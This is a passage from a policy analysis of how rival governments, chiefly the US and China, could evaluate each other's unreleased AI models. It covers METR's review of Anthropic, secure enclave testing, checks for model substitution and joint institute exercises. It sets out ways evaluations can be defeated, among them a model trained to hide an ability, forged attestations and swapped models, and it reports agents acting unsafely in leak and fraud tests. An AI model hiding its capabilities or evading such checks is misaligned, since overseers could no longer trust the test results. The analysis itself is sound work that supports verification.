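Anthropic also kept some control over which questions METR examined. Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. A government trying to verify a limit on development might want that kind of figure. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

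Redaction was less of a problem in the pilot with four companies earlier in the year, in which METR studied whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, since competitors would gain a great deal from learning how a company improves its models, while evidence about whether its agents misbehave is mainly embarrassing.

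### The pledge in the White House Accord

Anthropic linked METR's new access to a promise it had made two weeks earlier. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, not a reference to machines far beyond human ability.

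*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone doing this work and make sure the company acts on them.

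The third of these layers, the pledge on outside evaluators, concerns the controls. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works well without running any dangerous-capability tests. The company might also give an auditor much less access than METR had, or choose one with less expertise. Anthropic has brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators and is in early discussions with other organisations.

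The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord mentions possible later laws or regulations only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start".

The accord matters for mutual evaluation mainly because it could make outside scrutiny routine at the leading American companies. A firm that already has a desk, a laptop and a redaction policy for visiting evaluators could more easily host another group. But American companies inviting American evaluators doesn't give a foreign government any right to examine those companies, and China is not a party to the accord.

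### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the objection stated in its title and the question of how to ensure that the new arrangements produce useful results. METR's work at Anthropic offers a fair amount of material for judging how serious the objection is.

One of METR's earlier reviews supports the objection. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to additional non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very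 low, because of its own evaluation results and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. METR found this evidence more convincing than Anthropic's survey, and gathering it required far less access than METR had been given.

By contrast, a tester limited to the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report could not have made the correction that METR did. In that version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but placed it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under 2 and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

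A factor of 2 mattered because it is part of Anthropic's own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Cotra judged that the company had probably crossed the main threshold too.

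The objection is therefore right that access alone isn't enough, but access was necessary for some of METR's most useful findings. How a tester uses it matters just as much. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team can repeat a test to see whether it gets the same score, but it can't repeat fifteen confidential interviews in the same way.

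An evaluator may also see evidence that others cannot. METR's staff saw the redacted material and could reason from it, while the public got their conclusion and had to decide how far to trust it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. That could work for American legislators, but officials in Beijing have no such power. If they received only the redacted version, they would have to judge whether an American nonprofit's opinion of an American company was honest.

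Mutual evaluation would improve on this by letting the Chinese testers see the evidence themselves. But Anthropic withheld much of it from the public to avoid helping other developers, and a Chinese government team would be among the last groups it would agree to show it to.

### What a rival might get

Governments would probably not negotiate over all five levels at once, and could start from what each side's testers can already do without permission. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American testers can download those models, train them further and study their internals. The leading American developers do not publish the weights of their best models, so Chinese testers can at most send queries. An agreement to exchange the same level of access before release would therefore require a larger concession from the American side. Letting the other side's testers train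 a model is a small concession for a Chinese company that plans to publish the weights in a month, but a large one for an American company that never intends to publish them.

Letting each side query the other's unreleased model looks feasible. The owner could keep the model on its own servers and give the testers a room, a fixed number of queries and a few weeks. The testers would have to accept that the owner might read their questions, which could reveal what they know about weapons or which attacks worry them most. Agreeing on the questions in advance could reduce this problem, but then either developer could train its model to do badly on them.

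It is harder to imagine an owner sharing a version with reduced refusals, though it depends on what is being tested. For a cyber test, the owner could let the model attack an imitation network under supervision and delete the records afterwards. The testers would learn how well it did and perhaps pick up some ideas for attacks. If they could point the model at real software, they might also learn of flaws that nobody else knew about. In biology, the host might refuse to let foreign officials question an unrestricted model freely, and instead offer to run an agreed set of questions while they watched. This would be less useful because the testers couldn't follow up on a suspicious answer.

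Further training might be possible if the foreign testers specified it and the host's staff carried it out, much as OpenAI did the training for gpt-oss while METR commented on the method. The testers would then have to trust that the host had made a serious effort, which is hard when the host benefits from a low score. Direct access to internals seems infeasible unless technical protections can let testers study a model without taking it away.

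A host is least likely to offer broad access to its records and staff. Interviews are useful because the visitor can ask about anything, but a host that allows this can't protect its secrets. The two sides might be able to agree on something narrower, such as a list of the models a company is training or the amount of compute used for one of them. Neither disclosure would show that the list was complete.

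At the first two levels of access, two rivals could catch a model doing something dangerous, but they would struggle to show that one is safe. A low score would not rule out that the model was hiding an ability, that further training would bring one out, or that the owner had a stronger model elsewhere. This kind of testing could therefore support a rule that delays a release when testers demonstrate a danger, but it would give much weaker support to a rule that allows a release because they found nothing.

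Rival governments could adopt one of METR's terms without giving up much. If each government's testers had the right to state publicly that the host had withheld something, and whether it mattered to their conclusion, the host could still keep its secrets but couldn't present a partial inspection as a complete one.

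## Protecting secrets and proving which model was tested

Suppose the Chinese government let American testers ask an unreleased Chinese model 200 questions about biological weapons. The model's owner would worry that the testers might copy the model, and the testers would worry that the owner might read their questions or later release a different model from the one it submitted. Engineers can now deal with the first two worries fairly well if both governments trust the hardware, but the third is harder to deal with.

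### What each side could lose

The owner has most to lose if the weights leak, but a rival can also copy part of a model's ability without them, through a method called distillation. The rival asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Long answers to hard tasks are especially useful for this, and a dangerous-capability test produces many of them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who distill their models. They would be reluctant to let a Chinese government team ask those models thousands of questions.

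A secure test can nearly remove this risk by restricting what the testers take away. If they learn only how many of the 200 questions the model got right, they get less than 8 bits of information, because there are only 201 possible scores. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits. Baker and colleagues suggest that the output could be just a pass or a fail, which would also reassure an owner who never sees the questions.

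A score alone doesn't show whether the model refused to answer or cheated, so testers need to examine the runs to find out. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to allow this while protecting secrets. Human auditors could see some intermediate results while physically isolated from the outside, or an AI auditor could read everything and then have its memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust whoever built the AI auditor.

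The testers have secrets too. A good question about why a pathogen culture failed reveals what a government fears, and may itself be hazardous. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly. When a tester queries a model in the ordinary way, every question goes to the owner's servers.

### A secure test, step by step

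Secure testing relies on hashing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, and anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same hash. For example, the function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a hash that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. A good hash function also makes it impractical to work back from the hash to the file, or to construct a different file with the same hash. An owner can therefore share the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights.

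*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for model owners and testers who don't trust each other. Adapted to the biology example, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The two sides agree on a program that will load the model, ask the questions, mark the answers and output a score. Both read the code, though only the testers know the questions.
2. A machine with a trusted execution environment starts up with the agreed software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the protected environment. The chip signs a report containing the hash of the software and the public key, and both sides check the report before they send anything.
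3. The owner encrypts the weights and the testers encrypt the questions, so that only the protected environment can open them.
4. The machine decrypts the files and hashes the weights, the test program and the questions.
5. The program puts the questions to the model inside a sandbox, a closed compartment that stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the machine.
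6. Only the score comes out. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes from step 4, and both sides keep a copy.
7. When the company releases the model, the machines that run the public service also hash the weights they load. If the hash differs from the one in the signed statement, they refuse to run the model.

Schnabl and colleagues also built a prototype that worked but was very slow. They ran it on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of a small Llama model. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected AI chip. At that speed, a test in which the model writes a million tokens would take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes.

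Nvidia's hardware protection has improved a great deal since. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that it worked only on a single chip, which ruled out the largest models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured its effect on speed on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and found that it slowed well-configured models by only about 1–3%. With standard software the slowdown could be 30–40%, which they attributed to settings that operators can change. Each chip has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the server could hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

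Trials have also involved real testers. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot in which the privacy software group worked with staff from Anthropic and Britain's institute. They ran a biology dataset from the institute on a protected Nvidia chip, using an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, meaning that both the model and the questions stayed confidential. The model was a version of Gemini Flash Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the questions came from non-public sets belonging to Singapore's institute and MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium.

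These trials show that the procedure works when everyone wants it to work, but rivals would need much more than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits, the highest of which involves continuous checks that can resist deception. The Decoder reports that the lowest level roughly matches current practice and that the highest would be "treaty-grade".

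### Which kinds of cheating would show

The signed statement from step 6 shows that a particular file, run with a particular program on particular questions, got a particular score. Some kinds of cheating would make one of the hashes wrong, but others would not.

| Attempted cheat | Where it would show | How it could still work |
|---|---|---|
| The owner alters the test program to lower the score | Step 2, because the software's hash is wrong | The owner forges the chip's signature |
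| The owner reads the questions | Encryption prevents it from step 3 onwards | The owner breaks into the protected memory |
| The testers hide code that copies the weights | Step 1, when the owner reads the program | The owner overlooks the code, and the agreed output is large enough to carry something useful |
| The owner passes off an old report as new | Step 2, if the testers send a random number that the new report has to contain | The owner forges the chip's signature |
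| The owner submits a weaker model than it releases | Step 7, when the hashes differ | The public service doesn't provide a signed hash |
| The owner sends some users' requests to a different model | Step 7, if every answer comes with a signed record | Only some of the machines provide records |
| The owner trains the model to hide an ability | Nowhere, because the hashes match | The testers accept the low score |

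An owner could also keep a stronger model that it never declares, and no step in the test would reveal it.

The two sides could carry out the first six steps with one server and a few weeks of preparation, but step 7 requires the company to change how it runs its whole service. Some cloud companies already offer something close to this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected environment. The service's public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the standing instructions, so customers can check what they are using.

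The leading developers' own services don't yet give customers a signed record of which model ran, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Google rents out protected machines, but customers who query Gemini through its cloud can't get such a record. Anthropic has published a technical approach, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a service that provides one. *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could provide these records within two to three years if a regulator required them. Until then, an owner could submit one model for testing and release another, and there would be no signed record of the released model to compare with the hash from the test.

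### Whether the chips would withstand a state

Every row of the table depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. Scher and Thiergart doubted this in 2024, because Nvidia had not designed its protection to resist advanced physical attacks and AI chips had not been tested enough in the real world. Baker and colleagues, who are more pessimistic, think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and point out that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly bypassed leading companies' protections. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once they have made the chip.

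Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, carried out such an attack with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. They forged signed reports and passed Nvidia's check while running AI work with no protection. Intel and AMD consider attacks of this sort out of scope. That may be reasonable when a bank rents machines from a large cloud company, but in a mutual test one of the two rivals has physical access to the server.

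The machine's location therefore matters a great deal. If it is in a Chinese data centre, the hosts could try to read the American questions or forge the score, and if it is in an American one, the testers could try to extract the Chinese weights. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators have responded by accepting only machines in known secure locations, so the buyer has to trust the site's physical security as well as the chip.

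The manufacturer also has to be trustworthy. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American, and a Chinese official might reasonably suspect that American intelligence agencies had secret access to their chips. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced similar protections, but American officials would have the same worry about Huawei. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test separately on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each side can rely on the result it trusts. They acknowledge that this makes leaks more likely, since one compromised machine is enough to expose the model and the questions. If two manufacturers' chips each had an independent 10% chance of a secret weakness, the chance that an owner could forge matching results on both would be only 1%, but the chance that at least one would leak would be 19%.

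This is a smaller problem for the test than for the public service. Two governments could inspect and guard a few servers, but a popular model runs on a huge number of chips. For scale, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's older H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

### Trusted rooms, inspectors and version records

One alternative is a small data centre that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the testers supply and operate the computers, so the model's owner can't tamper with the result. The owner's side, or someone it trusts, controls the surrounding room and can block radio signals, watch every cable and search people as they leave. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both rely on physical security, which governments have far more experience with. This seems the most promising arrangement for a first test between rivals.

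It still has practical problems. The model may depend on the owner's own type of chip, so engineers might have to convert its code to run on the testers' machines. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it may be hard to confirm that the owner has brought the right model. The testers could hash the weights they receive, but they would again need something to compare the hash with.

Inspectors could instead watch the owner's staff run the test. This wouldn't have to wait for better chips, and Scher and Thiergart consider it an improvement on letting developers report their own results. But an inspector can't tell by looking at a machine which weights it has loaded, and may not even be sure that the code on the screen is the code that is running. Finding out requires deeper access to the owner's systems, which the owner wants to avoid.

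A developer can also keep a tamper-evident record of its models, with a signed history of each version and what its engineers changed. An inspector can then trace a released model back to the one that the testers examined. Companies already use similar records for ordinary software, but AI developers make many adjustments for speed that the record would have to include, and someone who controls the underlying computers might falsify the record.

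Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate how long it would take to design and introduce most of these methods. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

| Method | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports its own results | High | Under 1 year |
| Testers repeat their tests on the public service | Medium | Under 1 year |
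| The developer keeps tamper-evident version records | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Protected chips run the test and compare hashes | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Both sides use a data centre they trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. The estimates date from November 2024 and assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. No such political will has emerged, so the passage of two years doesn't mean that some of these methods should be ready by now. They also warn that if existing AI chips have flaws that nobody can repair, even the simple guarantees of a secure test could take several years.

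Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but that rivals will probably be able to get round the technical methods until research progresses substantially. They don't give comparable dates for particular methods. A more recent survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), still lists signed records from protected chips among the methods that need more research before a treaty could rely on them. The measurements on B200 chips show that protection is fast enough, but not that it is secure.

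### Checking the model after release

If the public service doesn't provide signed hashes, testers could query the released model and see whether it behaves like the one they examined. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that such behavioural tests can't establish that a service is running the expected version. The tests might still catch a careless substitution.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied providers who secretly swap an expensive model for a cheaper one. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to tell different models apart by their writing with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish models from their own compressed versions, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Asking models about themselves didn't help much either, because they often gave the right family name but could rarely state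 their size or whether they were compressed. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. An owner who provided an honest signed hash during the test could still cheat in this way afterwards.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more sensitive method, for a provider that replaces only some of its answers. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. For each token in an answer, the auditor calculates how surprising the token is according to the claimed model, *s*, and how surprising the model's own choice would be on average, *H*. The auditor adds up the differences over the whole answer and divides by the standard deviation, where *σ*² is the variance for each token:

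z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

An answer from a different model tends to contain more surprising tokens, so its score is higher. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all the answers together. The auditor therefore adjusts the temperature setting until the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the count is higher than honest providers normally produce, the auditor flags the provider.

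In tests on real services, an audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. When a provider had replaced 10% of its answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The failures are more worrying for a treaty, because a government that wanted to cheat would probably use a close relative of the model it had submitted. In one case, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the method almost never detected a 10% substitution, and it detected only 7% of cases when a quarter of the answers came from the older version.

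The need for weights also favours the American side, because the leading American developers don't publish theirs. Repeated testing of any kind covers only publicly available services. Scher and Thiergart expect that the most advanced models may run mainly inside companies or governments, where foreign testers have no access.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check a service without relying on its AI chips. A device would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspecting side would receive only the hashes, and the owner could use simple optical splitters to confirm that nothing else was leaving. Later, the inspecting side could pick some hashes at random and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility. Staff there could run the same questions through the model the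 testers had examined and compare the answers.

If the owner has misreported a fraction *p* of the records, *k* random checks have a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of finding at least one of them. With 3,200 checks, an inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who had misreported one record in a thousand. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, though they think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would work only if guards stopped data from leaving by another route. Models can also give slightly different answers to the same question, so engineers would have to make the re-runs precise enough for inspectors to tell an innocent difference from a substitution.

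### When the developer updates the model

Suppose that a week after the test, the company trains its model a little more to refuse a newly discovered trick. The weights may change only slightly, but the hash changes completely. An inspector comparing the two hashes can tell that the files differ but not by how much, so a minor safety fix looks the same as an entirely different model. Compressing the model to run on cheaper chips has the same effect.

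Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify their models after giving them to outside testers and before releasing them. If an agreement required a full test for every new hash, and each test took a week or two, a company that updated its model weekly could not keep up. It would also have a reason to delay safety fixes.

A better rule would let the owner show how the new version came from the old one. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype does this for compression. A protected machine loads the full model, compresses it and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions, so anyone who accepts the original can also accept the compressed version. They expect the same step could cover further training. Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed training on eight chips by 10–13%, which seems tolerable for a short update.

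The two governments would still have to agree on how much change to allow. They could limit the computing power used for updates after each full test, perhaps to 1% of what the original training used. This limit is simple to state, but computing power is a poor guide to how much an update matters, because a short round of training or a new set of tools can make a large difference.

Setting different rules for different kinds of change would probably make more sense. The owner could compress the model freely if it kept a signed record. Training that only adds refusals might require the testers to repeat a few of their most important questions. Further training in biology or hacking, or a major new set of tools, would require a full test. The limit on computing power could stay as a backstop. All updates since the last full test would count towards it, so that an owner couldn't turn the approved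 model into a much stronger one through a series of small steps.

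## Joint testing by government institutes

If American and Chinese officials ever test each other's models, they will have to agree on how to run the tests and what to do when their scores differ. Allied governments have run joint tests since 2024, mostly on models that anyone could download. They found that small differences in method can change a score by several points, and that even a close ally can lose access to an unreleased model at short notice.

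### Who belongs to the Network

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the Network has no experience of testing between rivals.

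The Network, which Britain is coordinating in 2026, dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025 and narrowed its focus to the science of measurement. The narrower focus would make it easier to include a rival government one day, because two governments can compare ways of measuring a model without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, members agreed that testers should decide what they are testing for before they begin, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain their results are. The members did not settle how much to reveal when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Canadian institute has since argued for openness with exceptions, including data on chemical, biological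 and nuclear hazards, hacking datasets and ways of defeating safeguards. American and Chinese testers would mostly want to compare these kinds of material.

### Three joint exercises

The Network's members have published the results of three joint exercises.

| Date | Models | Tasks | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the tests, with advice from other members |
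| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore and Japan led on languages, Britain on hacking |
| July 2025 | Six anonymous models, two of them used only as judges | Data leaks and fraud in nine languages; hacking | Singapore led on leaks and fraud, Britain on hacking |

The pilot in November 2024 used easy, public tests because the institutes wanted to learn how to work together. Three of them gave the same model the same mathematics problems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but Singapore's team scored it at 89.9%, the British at 94.8% and the Americans at 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and allowed the model different amounts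 of room to reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so about 60% of the errors its team first counted came from the set-up.

The reading test produced a larger gap, and this time no team had made a mistake. Some of the test's questions can't be answered from the passage. Its F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. The American team got 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. If the governments had agreed on a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

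Allies could resolve this because they were willing to show each other everything. In a test of an unreleased Chinese model's knowledge of pathogens, the code, logs and answers would all be sensitive. Without them, neither side could tell whether a six-point gap was innocent or an attempt to cheat.

For the second exercise, members translated questions about crime, privacy and similar risks into ten languages, including Mandarin Chinese. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. The automated grades looked fairly consistent across languages, but *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. Reviewers also sometimes disagreed about answers within a single language, despite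 detailed grading guides. American and Chinese testers would need reviewers fluent in both English and Mandarin, and a way to settle disputes between those reviewers.

Britain ran the hacking tests, which consisted of 800 attempts at Cybench tasks in English and Korean and 130,000 attempts at questions from a test that France had built for its own use. The members had agreed on the settings beforehand and used the same software, so they spent less time reconciling results than in November. This is encouraging because rivals could do the same without revealing anything about their models.

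The third exercise, dated 17 July 2025 in the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States. One part tested two models on about 1,500 tasks that could lead them to leak private information or assist in fraud. Even in its best language, the better model acted safely in only about 57% of cases, and the other in about 35%. Models in an earlier, conversation-only exercise had reached about 99%, though the models and topics differed. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages.

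For the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU testers started from common settings and then varied them. One model's accuracy fell as they made its output more random, while the other's hardly changed. Doubling the text a model could produce per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, added almost no successes. Staff who read the records found that the models had run into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the scores too low.

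### What the members shared

In the first two exercises, the institutes tested models that any member could download, so nobody had to grant access. The third included models with closed weights, but UK AISI describes none of them as unreleased. Members shared methods, translations, records of test runs and, for the French hacking test, a set of questions. There is no public sign that they have used the Network to share access to an unreleased model.

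They also avoided having to act on what they found. The second exercise's report warns readers not to treat its results as evidence that a model is unsafe or fit for release. A first exchange between rivals might well need a similar disclaimer. China and the United States could probably copy the Network's exercises almost exactly, using open-weight models from both countries. That would give them practice in measurement, but not in guarding an unreleased model or deciding what to do after a bad result.

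Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. It covers existing tests that a program can mark, and leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, uplift trials and the interpretation of results. That is a sensible place to start, since new testers usually begin with automated tests, but the hacking and biology scenarios depend heavily on the parts left out. Under the guidance, testers should always score answers in the same way but may need to prompt each model differently to get its best performance. This distinction would help rivals, because two governments could fix the scoring rules in advance and leave each team free to elicit the model's abilities as it saw fit.

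UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions no fourth exercise. Members plan to write further guidance next, with particular attention to agents.

### From joint tests to the executive order

The American and British institutes went further in their work outside the Network. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute new models before and after release, as Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. These tests are the closest precedent for two governments examining an unreleased model together. But both models came from American companies, so access was one-way and only American companies had secrets at stake.

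The American institute, then named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having already renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the institute had done more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified facilities.

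On paper, this was better access than any other outside tester is known to have across so many companies. But the institute was in trouble. In April, the White House had removed Collin Burns, the institute's chosen head, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In June, officials told the institute to pause public reports on the models it reviewed, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported. In November, the institute still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

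Responsibility for the most sensitive testing had meanwhile shifted. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which does not mention the institute by name. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency are to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with the government to choose those partners. The aim is to let defenders of important systems use the model early. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

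The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would add some time and cost. It would also make American results a little more credible abroad, though the centres work for the US government too.

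In practice, the government's requests have been hard to refuse. In June, it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The administration also blocked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds and restored access only after weeks of negotiation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official maintained that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. These cases suggest that Washington could act on a worrying test result without a licensing law.

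They do not make a mutual arrangement much easier. Two governments can't use a threshold as a common standard if one of them keeps it classified. Choosing an American partner would also be awkward. The NSA has the authority, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that it wants to see every model. But Beijing would be very unlikely to invite a spy agency to examine an unreleased Chinese model. The institute at the Commerce Department would be more acceptable, but it has much less influence.

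### Britain's access depends on Washington

Transformer reports that Britain's institute is the British government's main office for frontier AI and has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the American institute. Companies trust it enough to let it switch off their models' filters against hacking during tests. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing.

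None of this protected Britain in September 2026, when the White House asked to review new American models first. It wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model to the institute. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a newspaper report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

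The White House's reason has some merit. Whoever first has a model that is very good at finding software flaws gets a head start in repairing their own systems and attacking other people's. If that made Washington hesitate over Britain for a few weeks, it would matter far more with China. Testing an unreleased model's hacking ability may therefore be a poor choice for a first exchange, unless the model runs in a closed facility where visitors can't direct it at real software.

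The episode also suggests that any promise of access would have to bind the government as well as the company. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the British institute for years, yet a request from Washington put that work in doubt. A Chinese tester invited by an American company would have even less assurance of access.

### Testing DeepSeek without its consent

The American institute can test Chinese models with published weights without an invitation. America's AI Action Plan, a Trump administration policy, directs the institute to evaluate them. In September 2025, the institute published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek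 model.

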